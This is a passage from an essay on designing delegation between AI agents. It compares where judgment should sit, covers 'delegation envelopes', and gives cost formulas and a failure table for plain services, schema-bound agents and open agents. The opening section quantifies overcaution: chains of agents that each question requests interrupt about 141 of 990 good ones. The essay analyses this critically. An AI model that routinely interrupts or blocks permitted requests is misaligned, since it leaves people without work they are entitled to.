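The argument about chains leaves out that when every agent checks requests, more good ones are interrupted too. Suppose each of three agents independently questions 30% of bad requests and 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 requests, 10 are bad. The chain questions about 7 of those, compared with 3 if only one agent checks. But it also interrupts about 141 of the 990 good requests, compared with about 50. Questioning requests is therefore useful only if agents can tell which ones to question, and the results from Liu and colleagues suggest that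 models are worst at this.

Tomašev and colleagues would skip careful delegation for tasks below a "complexity floor", which are so short, certain and unimportant that negotiating and checking would take more effort than the task is worth.

### Judgment at one point

The opposing position is that only one component of a system should use judgment, and the rest should be deterministic. A shop would have one agent, which reads the customer's message and asks the customer about anything unclear. That agent would then send a structured request to the courier's ordinary web service. Behavior would vary only at the stage where the customer can still be asked, and programmers could test the rest in the usual way. The post that called agents "not tools" similarly advised keeping searches and bookings in structured tools.

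*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) applies this idea where the stakes are much higher. When sensors in a patient's home suggest a sudden change, such as a stroke, a written policy rather than a language model's judgment determines whether the system uses its emergency route. If the evidence conflicts, the system refers it to a person.

Fixed rules can also limit an agent without replacing it. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", a set of conditions under which the agent may act alone. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and refuses or passes the matter up outside it. If the agent is unsure whether the conditions hold, it acts only when the probability that they do exceeds a threshold, which is higher for more severe actions.

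A simple cost comparison shows how to set such a threshold. Let p be the probability that the receiver has understood the request correctly, L the cost of acting on a misunderstanding, c the cost of asking, and s the chance that asking settles the matter. The receiver should act without asking if:

```
s · (1 − p) · L < c    →    p > 1 − c / (s · L)
```

If a question costs $0.50 and always settles the matter, a courier's agent should be 95% sure before it risks a $10 mistake by acting without asking, and 99.75% sure before it risks a $200 one. If only a quarter of its questions settle the matter, being 80% sure is enough to risk the $10 mistake, because asking is less useful.

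The shop's agent can't see what the courier knows, such as a fraud report, but the courier can write rules into its service for anything it can foresee. Judgment at the courier's end helps only with information that no rule covers. For example, a note in the customer's file might say that a relative has been redirecting their post. A web service would ignore the note, while an agent could read it and ask the customer. Keeping judgment at one point is therefore a sensible default, and a receiver needs its own only if such cases are common or harmful enough.

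### A balance lookup, an address update and a trip plan

An agent behind a fixed schema is a third option, between a plain service and an open agent. It can read a request in ordinary language, but it can reply only in a few set ways. For an address update, it could name the field to change, choose a question from a list, refuse with a code, or hand the case to staff. Ordinary code then makes the change.

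To compare the three, let a be the share of requests that need judgment, r the share of those that the receiver handles correctly, and v the share of ordinary requests that it spoils because its behaviour varies:

```
failures = a · (1 − r) + (1 − a) · v
```

The table gives the expected failures per 1,000 requests, assuming r = 0 and v = 0 for a plain service, r = 60% and v = 1% for an agent behind a schema, and r = 80% and v = 5% for an open agent. These values of r and v are invented, and a real caller should replace them with its own test results.

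| Task | Requests that need judgment | Plain service | Agent behind a schema | Open agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance lookup | 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Address update | 5% | 50 | 30 | 58 |
| Trip plan | 90% | 900 | 361 | 185 |

At these rates, the plain service is best when fewer than about 1.6% of requests need judgment, the agent behind a schema is best between about 1.6% and 17%, and the open agent is best above that.

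A balance lookup has one right answer, and the account number fully specifies the request. The service can check permission with a rule. An agent's judgment can improve almost nothing here, so nearly all the variation it adds to the responses makes them worse.

The address update benefits from some judgment, because customers write things like "use my office from now on". The possible outcomes are few enough to list, and a postcondition check can catch many of the changes an agent spoils. But the choice depends on how the errors are weighted. If mishandling a request that needs judgment counted ten times as much as spoiling an ordinary one, the open agent would do better, with a weighted total of about 148 against 210. The courier could first try a schema that sends more doubtful cases to staff, which might raise r without the open agent's extra variation.

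Trip planning should go to an agent that can use its own judgment, because a plan depends on preferences that no fixed form can cover, and the traveller can easily reject a poor plan as long as nobody has paid for anything. Once the traveller approves the plan, each booking should go to a plain web service, because the request no longer needs interpretation and a flight may be hard to refund.
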